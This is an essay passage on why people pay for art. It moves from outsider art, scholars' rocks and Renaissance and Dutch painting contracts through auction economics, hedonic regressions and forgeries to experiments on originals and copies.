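Henry Darger worked as a hospital janitor in Chicago and spent his evenings on an illustrated fantasy novel of more than 15,000 pages. His landlord found it in 1972, a few months before Darger died. Individual pictures from it have since sold for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vivian Maier, a nanny, took more than 100,000 photographs and showed them to almost nobody. In 2007, after she fell behind on the rent for her storage lockers, a local historian paid about $400 at auction for a box of her negatives. Galleries now sell prints from her negatives for thousands of dollars each.

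As with Whistler's *Nocturne*, the price rose without any further labour, once other people learned of the pictures and began to compete for them. Buyers also learned the story of a janitor or a nanny with a secret, which dealers use to sell the pictures, and nobody knows what they would fetch without it. These two cases are famous because somebody happened to look before throwing things away. Most unsold work probably never finds a buyer at any price.

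Art that nobody was paid for may still have been worth making. In a 2022 survey for the National Endowment for the Arts, the US government's arts funder, about half of American adults said they had made or performed art in the past year, and very few of them do it for a living. Economists can estimate what this is worth to people from what they give up for it. Suppose a nurse turns down an extra shift worth 100 euros to attend a life-drawing class that costs 20. The class is worth at least 120 euros to her, minus whatever she would have paid just to avoid the shift. Her drawings might not sell for 5 euros. She was paying mainly for an afternoon of drawing, so an image generator that could produce similar drawings wouldn't replace most of what she paid for.

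People can also value a thing more because they made it. Norton, Mochon and Ariely tested this in *The IKEA Effect* (2012) by having amateurs fold origami and then bid their own money to keep it. They bid 23 cents on average for their own work, nearly as much as other people bid for origami by experts, but those other people bid only 5 cents for the amateurs' pieces. The sums are tiny and folding origami is a small task, but the result is some evidence against the view that buyers reward effort as such.

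### Stones and crystals

For more than a thousand years, Chinese collectors have prized oddly shaped stones, most of them limestone. They placed large ones in gardens and small ones, known in English as scholars' rocks, on their desks. Water and weather did most of the shaping. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, critics of the Tang dynasty (618–907) already held that a good stone should be lean, full of holes and richly textured. Robert Mowry, a former curator at the Harvard Art Museums, compares the taste for such rocks to the taste for abstract sculpture in his essay for Christie's *Beyond White Clouds*.

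Collectors did much of what an artist does by choosing which rocks to keep and how to mount them. The most admired rocks came from Lingbi in Anhui province, and the twelfth-century cataloguer Du Wan wrote that not even one or two in a hundred looked good from all four sides, so finding one meant sorting through many others. Mowry notes that the same rock can look like a person when mounted upright and like a mountain range when mounted on its side.

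Strong demand also brought more stones on to the market. By the late Tang, rocks with natural holes were running short in Taihu, a lake near Suzhou. Local families began to carve their own, then left them in the lake for several decades for the water to finish. *Scholars' Rocks*, a text from the Ringling, an art museum in Florida, lists cutting, trimming, carving and polishing among the steps by which a stone may become a scholar's rock. Many of these objects therefore involved more human labour than their appearance suggests. But the Taihu carvers went to great trouble to hide their work, presumably because buyers wanted stones that seemed untouched, not visible signs of effort.

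Buyers also care about who owned a stone before them. In 2025, Sotheby's estimated that *A 'lingbi' scholar's rock*, about half a metre long, would sell for $6,000 to $8,000. Its estimate for *A 'Lingbi' Scholar's Rock Qing Dynasty* was 1.8 to 2.5 million Hong Kong dollars, or roughly $230,000 to $320,000. The more expensive stone carries inscriptions by Gu Wenbin, a noted nineteenth-century collector, and the scholar Yu Yue, who titled it "Peak of Clouds after Rain". Their names probably account for much of the difference, but the stones also differ in shape and quality, and an estimate is only the auctioneer's guess at a price.

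Mineral specimens have value although nobody made them, and collectors usually pay less for a crystal that somebody has repaired or polished. People still have to dig the crystals out unbroken and clean them. The best specimens cost hundreds of thousands of dollars because collectors want something beautiful that they would struggle to find again. Rarity alone can't explain these prices. Some of the rarest minerals on Earth occur only as dull specks that sell for a few dollars, and an outstanding crystal of quartz, which is extremely common, can be very expensive.

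People who buy crystals also care how a crystal formed. Anyone can grow bright, stepped crystals of bismuth on a kitchen stove, and these are cheap. A dealer who sold a laboratory crystal as a natural one would be cheating the customer, even if it looked just as good, because the customer is paying extra for something no person made. People evidently will pay more for an object because of its origin without wanting that origin to be human.

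### Congo's paintings

In June 2005, the London auction house Bonhams offered three abstract paintings by Congo, a chimpanzee who had painted at London Zoo in the 1950s with the encouragement of the zoologist Desmond Morris. Bonhams expected £600 to £800. McCormack (2005) reports in *Pollock's?* that the paintings sold as one lot for £14,400. A Warhol and a Renoir in the same sale did not sell. The head of the department admitted that the auctioneers "had no idea what these things were worth", according to CBS News' *Dead Chimp's Art Sells Big*.

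One sale at 18 times the upper estimate is weak evidence of wide demand, because an auction needs only two determined bidders. The winner, an American collector named Howard Hong, said that the paintings represented "the complete evolution of mankind". That is a reason to want a painting by a chimpanzee, and it would not apply to an identical canvas by an art student. Famous owners may also have raised the price, as Jeffries names Picasso, Miró and Dalí among the people who owned Congo's paintings. The supply was also limited to about 400 pictures, since Congo died in 1964.

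The novelist and critic Philip Hensher, unimpressed, pointed out in *Art that makes a monkey out of us all* that auction houses sell whatever they can make money from, so a sale proves neither that a thing is good nor that it is art. He is right, but Hong still paid for the paintings, whether or not they were art. A better reason for caution came in 2019, when Morris sold most of his own collection through a London gallery. The works were priced from £1,500 to £6,000, according to It's Nice That. Hong had paid an average of £4,800 each for his three, which is more than £6,000 in 2019 money. Some of the excitement of 2005 was probably due to novelty, and Morris was now offering about 55 works at once.

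Congo's pictures contain no human brushwork, but an animal with hands and eyes made them, and Morris believed that Congo had a sense of composition. Some buyers may have regarded Congo as an artist. Congo also painted without being paid. In *The Biology of Art* (1962), Morris described another ape that began to receive food for its drawings and soon produced any old scribble before holding out its hand for the reward. The story fits the view that payment spoils art, but it is only an anecdote.

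### Choosing in place of making

In 1917, the French artist Marcel Duchamp took a factory-made urinal, signed it "R. Mutt" and submitted it to a New York exhibition under the title *Fountain*. The organisers had promised to show any member's work, but they kept this one out. An unsigned article in a small magazine, *The Blind Man*, argued that it did not matter whether Mr Mutt had made the fountain with his own hands, because he "CHOSE it". Duchamp called such objects readymades.

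Duchamp's original *Fountain* disappeared, and in 1964 he let a dealer in Milan issue an edition of eight, which craftsmen made by hand from an old photograph so that they would look mass-produced. One of them sold for about $1.8 million in 1999. More skilled labour went into it than Duchamp had put into the original, but it would have been worth far less without his name.

*Comedian* (2019), by the Italian artist Maurizio Cattelan, is a banana fixed to a wall with duct tape. Buyers at an art fair in Miami paid $120,000 or more for each copy in an edition of three. They received a certificate and installation instructions, and they replace the banana when it rots. In November 2024, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun paid $6.2 million for one at Sotheby's. The banana had cost 35 cents at a fruit stand that day, and Sun later ate it in front of journalists. He may have been buying publicity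 along with the work. Even so, others had also bid millions for it, although they could have taped a banana to a wall at home if they only wanted to look at one.

Counting the decades that Cattelan spent building a reputation would raise the same problem as Whistler's lifetime of knowledge. The choice itself took little effort, and almost anybody could have made it. Sun's certificate was valuable because Cattelan had made the choice and had promised to issue very few certificates. Someone who generates 40 pictures of a lighthouse and keeps one also makes a choice, arguably a more careful one. By Duchamp's standard she may call the picture her work, but she still has to find a buyer who cares that she was the one who chose it.

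## What were patrons paying for?

The price of *Comedian* had almost nothing to do with its materials. In fifteenth-century Italy, gold, blue pigment and wood could account for half the price of a painting. Buyers often wrote down what they expected for their money, and many of them were patrons, people who commissioned or supported an artist instead of choosing among finished works. From their contracts, letters and account books, historians can separate the painter's labour from the other things they bought.

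### Blue, gold and the brush

On 23 October 1485, the Florentine painter Domenico Ghirlandaio agreed to paint an *Adoration of the Magi* for the Spedale degli Innocenti, a hospital for abandoned children. The contract, published in English by SUNY Oneonta, required him to follow an agreed drawing, paint the panel "all with his own hand" and deliver it within thirty months. The blue had to be ultramarine worth about four florins an ounce. He would receive 115 florins, from which he had to buy the paint and gold. The hospital would pay three florins a month and the balance at the end. If he was late, he would owe 15 florins, and the friar who drew up the contract could lower the price if he thought the finished picture wasn't worth it.

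Painters made ultramarine from lapis lazuli, a blue stone imported from the East at great expense. The first extraction gave an intense violet-blue, and later ones gave weaker, cheaper blues. A copper-based blue cost much less but was duller and didn't last as well. Clients specified the grade to avoid disappointment, according to the art historian Michael Baxandall's *Pittura ed esperienze sociali nell'Italia del Quattrocento* (1978), the Italian edition of *Painting and Experience in Fifteenth Century Italy*. In 1408, for example, Gherardo Starnina agreed to use two-florin ultramarine for the Virgin Mary in a set of frescoes at Empoli and one-florin ultramarine for everything else.

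Buyers thought of a picture's price as materials plus the painter's work. When the merchant Giovanni de' Bardi paid Sandro Botticelli 75 florins for an altarpiece in 1485, he recorded 2 florins for blue, 38 for the gold and the preparation of the panel, and 35 for "his brush". Botticelli's skill and time made up a little under half of the total.

Baxandall argues that patrons shifted their spending from materials to skill during the fifteenth century. Later contracts mention gold and ultramarine less often and specify more strictly who must do the painting. One way to buy more skill was to ask for landscape behind the figures instead of gold, as a church in Perugia did when it hired Pinturicchio in 1495. Another was to insist on the master's own hand. In 1445, a religious brotherhood in Sansepolcro promised Piero della Francesca 150 florins for an altarpiece on condition that no other painter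 touched it. Luca Signorelli accepted terms more practical for a large fresco at Orvieto cathedral in 1499. He had to paint all the figures himself, above all the faces and everything from the waist up, and to be present while his assistants did the rest.

A master's time cost far more than his assistants'. When Fra Angelico painted frescoes for the pope in 1447, the Vatican paid him at a rate of 200 florins a year. His chief assistant, Benozzo Gozzoli, got 84, and two others got 12 each. A patron could spend heavily on skill by having Fra Angelico paint parts he would normally have left to his assistants.

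Some patrons set prices more crudely. Borso d'Este, the duke of Ferrara, paid for the frescoes in his Palazzo Schifanoia at ten bolognini (small silver coins) per square foot, which rewarded painters for working fast. One of the painters, Francesco del Cossa, complained to Borso in 1470 that this rate put him on a level with the worst assistant in the city. Borso refused to pay more, and Cossa left for Bologna.

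In 1458, Lodovico Gonzaga, the ruler of Mantua, offered the painter Andrea Mantegna a salary of 15 ducats a month, plus a house, firewood and enough grain for six people. In return, Mantegna painted frescoes and panels, but he also designed drinking vessels and drew a pair of exotic fowl for a tapestry. Gonzaga did not always pay on schedule, but he was buying first claim on Mantegna's time, for whatever work he needed.

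Several hundred painting contracts survive from this period, most for pictures now lost. They follow no standard form, so Baxandall's shift from materials to skill is a tendency in a patchy record, and he notes that not every client followed it. The contracts also record only what people promised. Ghirlandaio later received seven florins for the predella, the strip of small scenes below the main picture, on top of his 115, but an assistant, Bartolomeo di Giovanni, painted it. Piero took far longer than the three years in his contract, and art historians believe another painter did some of the smaller panels despite the ban.

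### How much of it was by Rubens?

Patrons had to ask for the master's own hand because large workshops did so much of the painting. Peter Paul Rubens ran one of the busiest workshops in Antwerp. RKD's *Dulwich Picture Gallery II* describes how he worked out individual figures in drawings from life, then had his pupils and assistants take over before he corrected the result. Other masters added animals, landscapes or flowers.

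In 1618, Rubens wanted a collection of ancient sculptures owned by Sir Dudley Carleton, the English ambassador in The Hague. Carleton needed to get rid of them. *Peter Paul Rubens' Daniel in the Lions' Den* (Pollack, 2015) recounts that he had bought them in Venice for the king's favourite, the Earl of Somerset, but Somerset fell from power over a murder before paying, and Carleton still owed a dealer £500. On 28 April, Rubens sent Carleton a list of pictures he would give in exchange. He called them "the flower of my stock" (translation quoted in *Prometheus Bound*) and stated how much of each one he had painted.

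| Picture | Who painted it, according to Rubens | Size in feet | Price in florins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel among the lions | Rubens alone | 8 × 12 | 600 |
| Prometheus | Rubens, with the eagle by Frans Snyders | 9 × 8 | 500 |
| Lion hunt | Begun by a pupil, retouched by Rubens | 8 × 11 | 600 |
| Achilles dressed as a woman | His best pupil, retouched by Rubens | 9 × 10 | 600 |
| Saint Sebastian | Rubens alone | 7 × 4 | 300 |
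| Susanna | A pupil, retouched by Rubens | 7 × 5 | 300 |

Historians often cite this list as evidence that Rubens charged according to his own share of the work, and RKD states that pictures he painted alone cost more than those in which the studio had a part. The prices in the table barely show this difference. The *Daniel* and the lion hunt are nearly the same size and cost the same, although a pupil had begun one of them. Saint Sebastian cost only about a quarter more per square foot than Susanna. The clearest discount is on a *Last Judgement* by a pupil, for which Rubens wanted 1,200 florins. A German prince had paid him 3,500 for the original, but that was also much larger. Rubens assured Carleton in a later letter that he had priced the retouched pictures much lower and that people could scarcely tell them from originals, but he had an obvious interest in saying both.

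Carleton evidently did care, since he wanted only pictures that were wholly by Rubens, with tapestries and cash making up the rest of the exchange, according to *Daniel in the Lions' Den (Rubens)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. He does not seem to have wanted them for his own walls. On 1 September, about two months after Rubens sent the pictures, Carleton offered them to the king of Denmark, who declined. He later gave the *Daniel* to Charles I of England, probably in the hope of promotion. Pollack writes that Carleton had once found the business of art "contrary to my genius" and took it up because he needed gifts for powerful people. As a gift, a picture by Rubens himself was worth more than an equally handsome one by his pupils.

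A master could earn money from his reputation by taking on assistants as paying pupils, even before they had finished a picture. According to the painter and biographer Arnold Houbraken, in *Houbraken Translated*, Rembrandt's many pupils each paid him 100 guilders a year.

### By the figure and by the hour

The Bolognese painter Guercino priced his pictures by the number of figures in them and whether they were full or half length, according to the Pinacoteca Nazionale di Bologna's *Book of Accounts 1629-1666*. His brother Paolo Antonio began keeping a register of the workshop's income in 1629. A full-length figure typically cost 100 scudi, a half-length 50 and a head 25. When the Sicilian collector Antonio Ruffo offered 80 scudi for a whole figure, Guercino warned him that he would get a little more than half a figure.

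The number of figures was a rough measure of the work in a picture, because figures were the hardest part. It was a poor measure of Guercino's own labour, because he drew many trial compositions and kept changing his mind until late in a project, and he did not charge separately for any of this. His rate also included a premium for his reputation. His contemporary Guido Reni thought an ordinary painter got about 15 scudi a figure, so Guercino was charging nearly seven times as much.

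Reni preferred not to name a price. He relied on grand patrons to be ashamed of paying too little, and it worked. He received more than 3,000 ducats for an *Adoration of the Shepherds* painted in the early 1640s for a monastery in Naples. *The Market for Paintings in Baroque Venice* calculates that each figure in it cost more than a whole altarpiece by an ordinary painter. Prices also depended on where the painter worked. In 1625, a dealer told a client that the Milanese painter Cerano would probably accept 250 ducats for an altarpiece, but would get 500 if he moved to Rome.

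Veratelli points out that account books like Guercino's are rare. According to the Italian Ministry of Culture, Paolo Antonio kept the book carefully until he died in 1649, after which Guercino kept it less precisely.

Gerrit Dou of Leiden painted small domestic scenes in such fine detail that the brushstrokes are almost invisible. He charged by the hour, reportedly six guilders, when a skilled craftsman might earn little more than one guilder a day. A specialist writing for Sotheby's puts the usual price of pictures by Dou and his star pupil Frans van Mieris at 600 to 1,500 guilders. According to Ketterer Kunst, a good painting by another artist cost 20 to 30.

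At six guilders an hour, 600 guilders would pay for 100 hours of work. The stories about how slowly Dou worked are hard to reconcile with that figure and are probably exaggerated. In one version he spent three days on a broomstick the size of a fingernail, and in another he spent weeks on a broom. Two weeks at ten hours a day would have made the broom alone more expensive than many of his finished pictures.

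Dou's hourly rate does not explain why an hour of his time was worth as much as several days of a carpenter's. He could charge that much because rich buyers wanted a kind of finish that few others could supply. One of them, the diplomat Pieter Spiering, also paid him an annual fee. Grande Arte's *Douw's Works*, an old collection of anecdotes, puts the fee at 1,000 guilders, though a writer who was in Leiden at the time gave 500. The more believable account is that the fee bought only the right to choose pictures before other collectors, and that Spiering paid for the pictures separately. He may have taken much of what Dou produced for years, according to The Leiden Collection's *Gerrit Dou and His Collectors in the Golden Age*.

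### A chapel as a signal

These price lists don't explain why a patron would spend so much on a picture in a church, where other people would see it more often than he did. In *The patron's payoff* (2008), the art historian Jonathan Nelson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser draw on the economics of information to explain this. They treat a commission as a costly signal that advertises the patron rather than the painter. Michael Spence, who developed the theory of signalling, wrote the book's introduction, as caa.reviews notes.

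Suppose a reputation for great wealth is worth 1,500 florins to any banker, because it brings deposits, public office and good marriages for his children. A family chapel costs a rich banker 1,000 florins. A struggling banker would have to borrow at very high interest rates and sell property in a hurry, so the same chapel would cost him 2,000. The rich banker gains 500 by building, while the struggling one would lose 500. Only the rich banker builds, so anyone who sees a chapel can infer that its owner is rich. If the costs fell to 300 and 600, both men would build, and a chapel would no longer show which of them was rich.

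Francesco Sassetti, the general manager of the Medici bank, hired Ghirlandaio to decorate his chapel in the church of Santa Trinita in Florence. The chapel was unveiled on Christmas Day 1485, two months after Ghirlandaio signed his contract with the foundling hospital (Pfisterer 2018). Sassetti's costs included frescoes, an altarpiece and tombs for himself and his wife. The right to use a chapel was also expensive. The banker Filippo Strozzi paid 208 gold florins for the right to his in 1486, before any painting was done (Duits, *The Cost of Furnishing a Family Chapel*).

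Patrons also needed a church to agree to their plans, and the pictures had to be religious. Sassetti wanted scenes from the life of Saint Francis, his name saint. He seems to have tried a Dominican church first, but the Dominicans were rivals of the Franciscans and apparently refused the scenes.

The fresco of the pope confirming the rule of Saint Francis shows the benefit most clearly. The boys climbing a staircase behind their tutor in the foreground had no part in the story. They are the sons of Lorenzo de' Medici, the most powerful man in Florence and Sassetti's employer. The journalist Virginia Postrel calls their portraits good public relations. They flattered Lorenzo and showed everyone in church that Sassetti was close to him. Nothing in the fresco suggests that the Medici bank was in serious trouble under Sassetti's management. Nelson and Zeckhauser call this sort of selection "signposting"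 and outright exaggeration "stretching".

The theory fits some other evidence well. In 1478, a society of German bakers in Siena ordered an altarpiece of Saint Barbara for 90 florins. They wanted it to be as big and rich as one that Jacopo Borghesi had put up in the same church, except that the arched section at the top had to be at least a quarter higher. They must have expected people to compare the two.

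But almost any expensive object can be read as a signal, and patrons had other motives. The Florentine merchant Giovanni Rucellai wrote that spending on churches and palaces gave him great contentment because it served the honour of God, the honour of the city and his own memory. Baxandall adds that Rucellai had grown rich from lending at interest, which the Church condemned, so giving to churches was also a way of making amends. Baxandall also points out that pictures were cheap next to bells, marble floors or brocade hangings. A patron who only wanted to prove that he could afford to lose money had better ways to do it. Signalling also does little to explain why someone would keep a painting of the Virgin in a bedroom.

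If a commission was partly a signal, the patron needed an audience to recognise that the work was expensive, but he did not need the master to have painted all of it. Anyone could recognise gold, but recognising skill took a more educated public, or at least one that had heard of the painter. This may be why the contracts are strictest about faces, which people looked at most.

### Cheaper pictures for more people

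Most painters in the Dutch Republic sold from stock to people they might never meet, rather than waiting for a patron. John Michael Montias, who trained as an economist, wrote the classic studies of this market, and Honig (2023) credits his work on Delft with starting a lasting interest in the subject. Montias estimated that in the mid-seventeenth century about two-thirds of Delft's 30,000 people lived in households with paintings. The town's 4,000 or so houses held 40,000 to 50,000 pictures, or at least ten each on average. The cheapest had cost a few stuivers, twenty of which made a guilder.

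One reason for this abundance was a faster way of painting. Montias (1990), in *The influence of economic factors on style*, contrasts older landscapes, which painters built up in careful detail, with the "tonal" landscapes of Jan van Goyen and others. Van Goyen covered a whole panel with patches of light and dark paint and then picked out cottages and trees with a few touches. He could finish two or three pictures a week. The older kind typically fetched 70 to 100 guilders and the tonal kind 15 to 30.

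This looks much like the effect of the power loom on cloth. Montias assumed that labour was the main cost of a painting and that price followed cost where painters could enter the trade freely. Anyone who wanted to compete with Van Goyen had to work as fast as he did. Montias argued that the benefit of the quicker method therefore went to buyers, not to its inventors or their imitators. People who could previously afford only copies could now own originals. The Leiden Collection's *Leiden Fijnschilders and the Local Art Market in the Golden Age* likewise describes portraits of every size and price, no longer found only in the homes of the elite.

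The analogy with cloth fails in one respect, because cheaper production usually means a plainer product, but collectors did not regard tonal landscapes as inferior, and some distinguished collections included them. Montias thought that this might explain why the painters' guild in Delft required glassmakers and potters, but not painters of pictures, to make a test piece before they could become masters. Once a quick picture could be as good as a slow one, the guild's members could no longer agree on a standard, so the guild left the judgement to the market.

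Commissions still paid much better. In 1651, Van Goyen received 650 guilders for a view of a city, ten to twenty times what his ordinary pictures brought. Montias wondered whether Van Goyen took more trouble over work for a known client. Perhaps he did, but the size of the canvas, which is more than four metres wide, may also help explain the price.

Low prices then created an opening for expensive pictures, because some rich collectors did not want to fill their houses with 20-guilder ones. From the 1650s, painters such as Van Mieris and Johannes Vermeer followed Dou in working slowly for a few wealthy buyers. Montias estimates that Vermeer finished only about two major paintings a year. A single patron in Delft, Pieter van Ruijven, bought nearly half of what Vermeer produced in his mature years. This gave Vermeer a steady income but kept his pictures out of public view, which Montias thinks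 is partly why his name was nearly forgotten in the following century.

The evidence for Dutch prices has serious gaps. Much of it comes from auctions, lotteries and lists of dead people's belongings. Boers-Goosens warns that these sources give widely differing prices for the same artist and descriptions too vague to explain why, since a clerk might not record a picture's size or quality. Before the 1650s, notaries in Leiden rarely recorded the painter's name, according to The Leiden Collection. Most of the paintings are also gone. Montias doubted that even 100 of Delft's paintings were still in the town, because owners threw out the cheap ones long before they were old enough to be rare. Museum collections are therefore a misleading guide to what most people bought.

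### From canvases to careers

In nineteenth-century Paris, the state's Academy of Fine Arts dominated the training of painters, and an official exhibition, the Salon, determined whose work the public saw. A painter who won medals there could hope for state purchases and private commissions. Harrison and Cynthia White argued in *Canvases and Careers* (1993, first published in 1965) that this system broke down because it attracted far more painters than it could support. It also judged one canvas at a time, while painters needed an income that would last for a career.

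In the Whites' account, dealers and critics filled the gap. A dealer could buy a painter's work in quantity, advance money against future pictures and hold stock until prices rose, while critics taught the public why the work was worth having. Paul Durand-Ruel, the main dealer of the Impressionists, bought more than twenty paintings by Édouard Manet in 1872, when few other people wanted them. He paid about 35,000 francs, or roughly 1,500 francs each. He expected the paintings to gain value as Manet's reputation grew, so he had a reason to spend money promoting him.

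The new system also suited a new way of painting. Academic painters thought a picture should have a smooth finish, which took many hours after the composition was complete. The Impressionists left their pictures close to sketches. Montias compared this with Van Goyen's shortcut two centuries earlier. In both cases buyers came to accept pictures made without the most laborious stage, although many visitors to the first Impressionist exhibitions reacted much as Ruskin did to Whistler's fireworks.

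Historians have since questioned how sharp the change was. Cuypers (2012) thinks that the Whites' model exaggerates the break and concentrates on one part of the art world, and that continuity explains more. In *Revisiting Harrison and Cynthia White's Academic vs. Dealer-Critic System*, Saint-Raymond (2019) used records of Paris auctions from 1831 to 1925 to test whether the two systems were opposed. She found that the Salon and the market complemented each other from the 1850s to the 1870s. A buyer in those decades could take a painter's success at the Salon as a recommendation and then buy from a dealer.

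## Why does an original cost more than a perfect copy?

Sir Dudley Carleton wanted only pictures that Rubens had painted himself, although Rubens assured him that people could scarcely tell them from the ones he had merely retouched. Today a good scanner and printer can reproduce a painting closely enough to fool most visitors, yet collectors will pay only a tiny fraction of the original's price for the copy. Economists can explain fairly well how bidders set the price of the only original, but it is harder to explain why those bidders don't accept the copy as a substitute.

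### Two rich bidders

The price of a dead painter's work depends on the people who want it, as Ricardo saw, and at auction mostly on how much the second-highest bidder would pay. Suppose each bidder's willingness to pay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 900 euros. With *n* bidders, the expected price is then 900 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), whatever the picture cost to make. That is 300 euros for two bidders, 600 for five and about 814 for twenty. Each extra bidder raises the expected price by less than the one before.

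The price of an original also depends on how wealth is distributed among collectors. Suppose ten collectors have 20 million euros each, and each would spend 1 per cent of their wealth on a certain picture. It sells for 200,000 euros. If two of them had 60 million and the other eight had 10 million each, their total wealth would be the same, but the picture would sell for 600,000 euros.

Something like this may have happened to the most expensive art. Shaw (2026), in *The art world's billionaire problem is getting worse*, reports on research by the finance professor Rachel Pownall, who concludes from long-term US and British data that changes in income and wealth distribution have driven top prices since the Second World War, and that stock market gains mattered much less. Inequality and art prices have both risen for decades, but it is hard to prove from two rising trends that one caused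 the other. Spending is clearly concentrated, with 1,761 works, fewer than 0.3 per cent of the lots sold at auction, bringing in almost 45 per cent of the money in 2025.

All of this holds only if bidders want the original in particular. If a copy pleased them just as much, even billionaires would have no reason to pay more than a copy costs.

### What a name explains

A hedonic regression treats a painting as a bundle of characteristics and estimates how much each one adds to the price. Economists use the same method for houses, where the characteristics are things like bedrooms and location. A simple version for art is

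log *P* = α + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + *T* + ε

where *P* is the price, the *x*s record the artist, size, medium, signature, date and place of sale, *T* adjusts for the year, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. Because the price is in logarithms, each coefficient works roughly as a percentage. A coefficient of 0.3 on a signature, for example, would mean that signed works sell for about 35 per cent more than otherwise similar unsigned ones.

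Aubry, Kräussl and colleagues (2023), in *Biased Auctioneers*, collected data on 1.2 million paintings offered at auction between 2008 and 2015. Larger works, oil paintings, signed or dated works and self-portraits sold for substantially more. They used the sales up to 2014 to predict nearly 60,000 results from 2015, leaving out the cheapest artists and auction houses. A standard hedonic regression explained 67.7 per cent of the variation in (log) prices. A neural network that was also given a photograph of each painting explained 74.2 per cent. They then withheld some information from the network to measure how much worse its predictions became.

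| What the network was not told | Variation explained with the image | Variation explained without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| Auction house, place and month | 67.5% | 64.0% |
| The above, plus the artist's name | 43.8% | 38.7% |
| Auction details, plus size, materials, title and markings | 48.8% | 37.0% |
| Auction details, plus everything about the artist and the year of the work | 18.6% | 13.8% |

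Removing the artist's name lowered the network's performance by almost 24 percentage points, while removing the image lowered it by only 2.4 points when the network had all the other information. The image helped more, by about 12 points, when the network was not given a painting's size or materials.

These figures may understate how much buyers care about what a painting looks like. An artist's pictures tend to resemble one another, so knowing that a painting is by Picasso already gives a good idea of its appearance. The network also reduced each photograph to ten numbers, which may have lost details that a collector would notice. The auction houses' estimates explained more than 90 per cent of the variation. Their specialists know about a painting's condition and provenance, but bidders may also use the estimates to decide what to pay.

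*Deep Learning for Art Market Valuation* (2025) used sales from 1970 to 2024 to test whether images can make up for missing sales history when predicting a work's price. As that would imply, images helped most for works with no earlier sale on record. Overall, though, the artist's identity and the record of earlier sales were the strongest predictors of price.

An AI model trained to estimate the prices of paintings has rated a random street artist's work above a Picasso, according to ArtsJournal. Because the model estimates price rather than quality, its rating is little evidence that the street artist's picture was better. The model may have been right about the price, since half of the Picassos sold in Aubry and colleagues' data fetched less than $11,200.

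### The same picture under another name

Regressions compare different pictures, so they cannot fully separate the effect of the artist's name on price from the effect of the picture's appearance. Forgeries and changes of attribution separate the two better, because the picture stays the same while people change their minds about who painted it.

In 1937, the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren passed off his *Supper at Emmaus* as a lost Vermeer. Abraham Bredius, a leading expert, called it a masterpiece, and a Rotterdam museum bought it for about 520,000 guilders. During the war, the Nazi leader Hermann Göring acquired another of his forged Vermeers for 1.65 million guilders. The Dutch authorities arrested Van Meegeren in 1945 for selling a national treasure to the enemy. His defence was that he had painted it himself, and to prove it he painted another picture in Vermeer's style under guard.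 That picture sold in 1950, openly as a Van Meegeren, for 3,000 guilders.

That last picture was a different canvas, so the comparison is only approximate. Van Meegeren's confession also changed more than the name attached to the paintings. Vermeer left fewer than 40 known paintings, while Van Meegeren had shown that he could produce new ones on demand. People also began to see faults in the forgeries, such as faces that looked like 1930s film stars. Some of the fall in price may therefore reflect a lower opinion of the pictures themselves.

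More recent forgeries have followed the same course. According to the University of Luxembourg, the German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi imitated major modern artists, and his paintings sold for millions of euros before he was exposed. In *Can Machine Learning Predict the Price of Art at Auction?*, the art analyst Jason Bailey (2020) shows a fake Rothko that went from supposedly being worth millions to being "worthless". That is probably a slight exaggeration, since someone would surely pay a little for it as decoration.

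A new attribution can also raise a painting's price. In October 2021, Christie's in Amsterdam offered a small *Adoration of the Kings* as the work of someone in Rembrandt's circle, with an estimate of €10,000 to €15,000. It sold for €860,000. After many months of research, Sotheby's sold it as a Rembrandt in London in December 2023 for about £11 million (€12.8 million).

The 2021 price of €860,000 suggests that at least two bidders already suspected the picture might be by Rembrandt. If it was worth €15,000 without his name and €12.8 million with it, a buyer who thought there was about a one-in-fifteen chance that he painted it would pay €860,000, ignoring the cost of research and any dislike of risk. Bidders could examine the picture before both sales, so the difference in price came almost entirely from what they believed about its history.

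In 2013, the street artist Banksy had a vendor sell his canvases at a stall in New York without revealing who had painted them. The first customer arrived after four hours and bargained the price of two canvases down to $30 each. Chicago Booth's *Why We'll Invest in a Banksy* puts their market value at $150,000 or more apiece. But passers-by are a different group from auction bidders, and most could not have paid $150,000 for a canvas. The 5,000-fold gap therefore greatly overstates how much Banksy's name would have changed any one passer-by's willingness to pay.

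### Performance and touch

The psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom tried to find out why people care who made an object. In the five experiments of *Art and authenticity* (2012), participants read about an original and a duplicate and judged what they were worth. Newman and Bloom varied the type of object, such as paintings or furniture, and how the original and the duplicate were made.

One of the two explanations tested is that people value an artwork as a performance, a creative act that happened once. A copyist may need great skill but does not have to invent the picture. In one scenario, two artists produced matching paintings. Participants thought more highly of the second painting if the match was a coincidence than if its painter had copied the first. This fits the explanation, since the two pictures looked the same either way.

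The other explanation is contagion, the feeling that a person's touch leaves something of that person in an object. An essay in Boston Review gives the example of an ordinary polystyrene cup that becomes special when people learn it was the last one Elvis Presley drank from. Newman and Bloom found that the artist's physical contact with a work also affected its value. The Psychologist concludes from their results that a copy is worth less for both reasons, however close it is to the original.

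In later research with Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith, Newman found that people think about artworks more the way they think about persons than the way they think about most objects. Participants were more likely to say that a duplicate was not the same painting if the artist had painted the original himself, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*. Some said the artist had "poured his heart and soul into" the original. The hospital that made Ghirlandaio promise to paint "all with his own hand" may have held a similar view, or it may just have wanted better painting than his assistants could offer.

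*Art and authenticity* may have missed a third explanation. *The Mind in the Object* proposes that people value an object because it gives physical form to something a person wanted to express. Its experiments varied whether an object was handmade or machine-made, and whether a person or software had supplied its symbolic content. The effect on value appeared for symbolic objects but not for functional or purely decorative ones, and it could not be explained by scarcity, touch or creative performance. Experiments that label pictures as AI-made are also relevant to this idea.

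The experiments in *Art and authenticity* were hypothetical, so nobody had to pay. Participants also knew that originals usually cost more than copies. When asked what a duplicate was worth, they may have guessed its market price, even if they would have been equally happy to own the original or the copy.

### Veblen's spoons

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon worth ten to twenty dollars with a machine-made aluminium one worth ten to twenty cents. Both work equally well for eating soup. He granted that the silver spoon usually gives more pleasure to look at, but thought that most of this pleasure came from knowing that it was expensive. He estimated that if it turned out to be an imitation that only a trained eye could detect, its usefulness to the owner, including the pleasure of looking at it, would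 immediately fall by "eighty or ninety per cent, or even more".

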